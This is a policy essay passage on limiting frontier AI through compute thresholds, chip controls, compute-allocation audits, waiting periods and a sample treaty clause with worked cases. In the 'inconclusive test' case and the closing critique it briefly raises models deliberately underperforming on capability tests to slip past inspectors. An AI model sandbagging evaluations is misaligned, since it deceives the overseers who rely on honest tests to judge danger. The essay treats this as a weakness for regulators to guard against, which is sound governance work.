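The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Measuring every model's capabilities would be slow, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The strictest rules apply unless the Commission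 accepts the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users, among other things. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, a third of the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because of its test scores or popularity.

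The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer above the threshold and on the Commission below it. A treaty could divide the burden the same way, but it should not copy the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. That definition refers to the most advanced models, so a model that is dangerous today could fall outside it in two years because others had overtaken it. The number of customers a model has is also a poor guide for a treaty, since a secret military model would have none.

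Anthropic has proposed a filter with a stronger sanction. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside testers to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. By November, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use, which matters because a company can use a model for AI research without releasing it.

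The EU's rules require more paperwork and testing from a developer whose argument fails. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP by default, so a developer can't start one unless the technical body grants an exemption. Both put the burden of proof on the developer, but delay hurts the developer much more under MIRI's draft.

### A capability ceiling enforced through chips

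In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published Plan A, which uses control of chips to hold AI at a chosen level of ability. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues described the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction when they announced *AI 2040* (2026).

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI research would have become fully automated. They declare their chips and stop training new models. Training later resumes slowly, and companies have to publish their research so that other governments can see what they are doing and object. The parties pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts but works faster and more cheaply, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

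Inspectors in this plan need to know where the chips are and whether they are training models or only running them. The governments also need to agree on when a model has reached expert level. Checking the chips is easier. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, estimated that 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

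The missing 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips is still about 200,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could reach 10^27 FLOP in five months. Kokotajlo answers that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible while the open projects are advancing, but less convincing during a pause, when they have stopped and the covert project can read everything they have published.

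Plan A also lets the world's stock of chips keep growing. If the deal collapsed, governments could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, so Plan A calls for the parties to destroy any data centres built after the deal. In an online discussion of the plan hosted by AI Futures Project, one reader objected that someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Someone replied that the plan includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress. A contributor to the project would rather restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years.

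The authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

### Tightening the rules as capability rises

A government can also try to control the speed of progress, which advocates call pacing. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what the word meant in practice. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had offered four possible meanings in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*. They wrote with American law in mind, but consider the same options promising for an international agreement.

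| Option | Example | What auditors must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | That nobody is training a better model |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research that the company publishes | What each chip was doing |
| Limit on the models that may do AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | When training ended, and which models researchers use |
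| Maximum risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | How likely the company is to cause a catastrophe |

Lifland and colleagues would start with the pause, which is easiest to enforce, and move towards the risk limit, which they consider ideal but hard to run well. They would use either the minimum shares or the limit on research models, but not both. Their example of a risk limit, 1% a month, is very loose, because a company that stayed just under it every month would run a risk of about 11% a year (1 − 0.99^12).

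The minimum shares are the best example of a compute rule that responds to measured capability. Together they leave at most 5% of a company's compute for making models more capable. The government would track progress with a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and change the shares if models improved too fast. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all of the project's code and results, and few companies would publish work that helped their competitors.

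IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a similar conditional rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into other work, such as new applications.

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose such rules today with little preparation. One reader of the AI Futures Project post argued that no federal statute covers compute allocation and that an enforceable rule was four to six years away. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

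### Auditing how companies divide their compute

To enforce minimum shares, auditors need accounts of how a company uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours, its owner and, depending on the type of job, the model and data involved. The company converts different chips into one unit, and a mixture of AI and human reviewers classifies each job. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. Their example shows the allocation before and after a cap:

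| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that later feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the first two rows at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A cap set as a share of a company's compute permits more compute as the company buys chips. Once its total compute has grown 4.4-fold, 15% of the new total equals 66% of the old one. If compute doubled every six months, that would take about 13 months, so the share would have to keep falling to keep the limit equally strict.

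Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%. This would be tolerable in a rule about pace, because if research speed grows with the square root of compute, the company would progress about 18% faster than the rule intended.

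The same error would be too large for a low cap on training runs, because a forbidden run could fit within the missing 6%. An allocation audit can therefore support a rule about how a company divides its compute, but it cannot show that the company has trained no forbidden model.

The weak point is deciding which jobs count as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any job that makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit they have no crisp definition. Power readings can help show whether chips are training a model or running one, but not whether an experiment is for safety, so a rival's auditors would have to read the code. The auditors couldn't read transcripts from customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep them, so a company could try to hide its own research among those customers' jobs.

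A treaty would also have to give its auditors a legal right of access, like the one bank examiners have. Readers of the AI Futures Project's August post pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw that access if the findings started to harm it.

### Making new models wait

A waiting period limits what a company may do with a finished model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes speed limits on self-improvement one of five principles for American legislation. It proposes that a company wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and that a qualified agency be able to extend the wait.

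Anthropic itself has adopted only a 14-day delay, as an experiment. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026) calculated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of models separated us from disaster, delaying each by 14 days would gain 84 days.

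Even that assumes that research stops during the wait, whereas researchers would carry on with the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the effect:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

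These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release ten slightly better models and never have to wait. In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

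To enforce a wait, auditors would need to know three things: whether a model is significantly better than the last one, when its training ended, and whether anyone used it for capabilities research. Dean and Larsen's logs would help with the third, because they record which model launched each research job. Another reader of the August post noted that the end of training is harder to establish, because developers keep updating models after deploying them. The same reader worried that holding models back would let capabilities build up without any feedback from real use.

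### A model clause

The clause below puts these pieces into treaty language. The numbers are only illustrative, and "the Agency" is a technical body that the parties set up together.

> 1. Prohibited range. No party may train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. The Agency may exempt a model if the developer proves that it cannot work with human language, computer code or biological sequences.
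>
> 2. Licensed range. A developer needs a licence from the Agency before training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Inspectors may test the model at any stage and may suspend training while they do so.
>
> 3. Capability test. No one may keep or use a model of any size that raises the share of novices who complete the Annex A tasks by half or more, compared with similar novices who have only the internet. The developer of a licensed model must rule out such an increase, with 95% confidence, before using the model for anything except testing. For a model below the licensed range, a party that objects must show that the increase is more likely than not. The objecting party may demand access once the Agency finds its evidence credible. A party that refuses access loses the case.
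>
> 4. Revision. Each year the Agency estimates the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed set of test scores has fallen. It divides the limit in paragraph 1 by that factor, or by ten if the factor is more than ten. The limit never falls below the licence threshold, and only a unanimous vote can raise it.
>
> 5. Counting. A model's operations include all the training that contributed to its parameters, whoever did it.

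The upper limit is above what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, so tests would govern most of today's frontier models and the ban would cover larger runs. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would need almost ten months to reach 10^26. The licence threshold is much harder to police, because 80 H100s could reach it in a year. Inspectors would therefore catch unlicensed runs mainly in declared data centres.

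Annex A could use the cell-growing task. A trial of that task with 60 people per group would usually be large enough to clear a harmless model. A real treaty would need a similar test for each danger, and rules for models that already exist.

The revision rule lowers the upper threshold as algorithms become more efficient. The licence threshold stays at 10^24 because inspectors could hardly check a lower one, so the licensed range narrows. The two thresholds meet after 4.2 years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or after two years if they become ten times as efficient. Once the thresholds meet, nothing is left to license and the clause becomes MIRI's ban.

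### Three cases

**A large harmless model.** A weather service wants to train a forecasting model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Paragraph 1 prohibits this, so the service must prove that it qualifies for an exemption. It can do so fairly easily, because inspectors can re-run samples of the training and confirm that the data contained only measurements such as temperature and wind. Proving that a model was never trained on text is much easier than proving that a chatbot can't explain something. The service would lose some time but get its exemption.

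The exemption would not help anyone who later trained the model on text. Paragraph 5 carries the 2 × 10^26 operations over to the new model, which could not meet the exemption's condition. This case does not arise under EU law because the rules discussed here cover only general-purpose models.

Suppose a laboratory trains a small biology model with 5 × 10^22 operations, and a foreign government believes that it helps novices make viruses. The training run was too small to need a licence, so the burden of proof is on the objecting government. That government can run the trial itself if the model is downloadable, but if the model is secret, it first needs credible evidence, such as a whistleblower's account.

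Suppose 95% of novices succeed with the model and 55% without it. To show with 95% confidence that the model raises the success rate by at least half, the accuser would need about 270 people in each group, more than four times as many as a developer needs to clear a harmless model. The accuser would need far fewer under the lower standard of proof, which only requires showing that such an increase is more likely than not.

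Even if the accuser wins, people may already have copied the model. A drafter could require licences for biology models at a lower threshold, just as President Biden's executive order set a lower reporting threshold for them. A threshold a thousand times lower would be 10^21 operations, which one H100 can do in about a month. Inspectors could not enforce that threshold, but it would cover laboratories that intend to obey the law.

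**An inconclusive test.** A company trains a general model with 5 × 10^25 operations under licence. In the trial, 42 of 60 novices with the model grow cells successfully, compared with 33 of 60 without it. The success rate is 1.27 times as high with the model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 1.69, so the model may give no help or may exceed the limit of 1.5.

The company has the burden of proof, so the model stays locked. If the true figure is 1.27, the company would need about 285 people in each group for an 80% chance of clearing the model. Another trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran would take eight weeks. If the result had been good enough to clear the model, inspectors would still have needed to consider whether the model had deliberately underperformed.

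The same result, 1.27, would leave a model with 9 × 10^23 operations legal, because it does not make a 50% increase more likely than not. Developers would therefore have a good reason to build models just below the licence threshold, which is a drawback of using compute to decide who must prove what.

### Inherited weaknesses and human judgement

A critic could say that this clause can fail wherever either kind of limit fails. Developers can evade the licence by hiding chips, and the test can miss a model's capabilities if the model underperforms. Officials at the Agency also have to decide which evidence is credible, which exemptions are justified and how fast algorithms are improving. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

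*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a harsher version of this argument against rules that let a company proceed once it has argued convincingly that its model is safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Officials under great pressure to approve models would therefore rely on judgements with no principled basis, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. Westover adds that a rule which blocks only dangerous models may act too late.

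Combining the two limits can let through fewer dangerous models than either limit alone, or more, depending on how the drafter joins them. Suppose a compute limit stops 80% of dangerous models, a capability test stops 50%, and their errors are independent. If a model must pass both checks, 10% of dangerous models get through (0.2 × 0.5). If passing either is enough, as when a good test result exempts a model from a compute ban, 60% get through (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). Requiring both also stops more harmless models. If each check wrongly stops 5% of them, the two together stop almost 10%.

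The model clause mostly requires models to meet both kinds of limit, and developers cannot use a safety argument to exceed the upper limit with a general-purpose model. This answers part of Westover's objection. But in the worst case, the errors of the two limits are not independent. If a state trains a model on hidden chips, it evades the compute limit, and inspectors also never get to test the model's capabilities.

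Every design requires judgement. Parties to a compute ban must use it to set and relax the cap, and auditors of compute allocation must use it to classify research. Plan A tries to discipline officials by making companies publish their research, so that outsiders can see when officials have ignored a warning. A treaty can also settle in advance who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under this clause, the developer of a licensed model gains nothing by prolonging a dispute, because the model stays locked until the dispute ends, but the owner of a small model would gain time.
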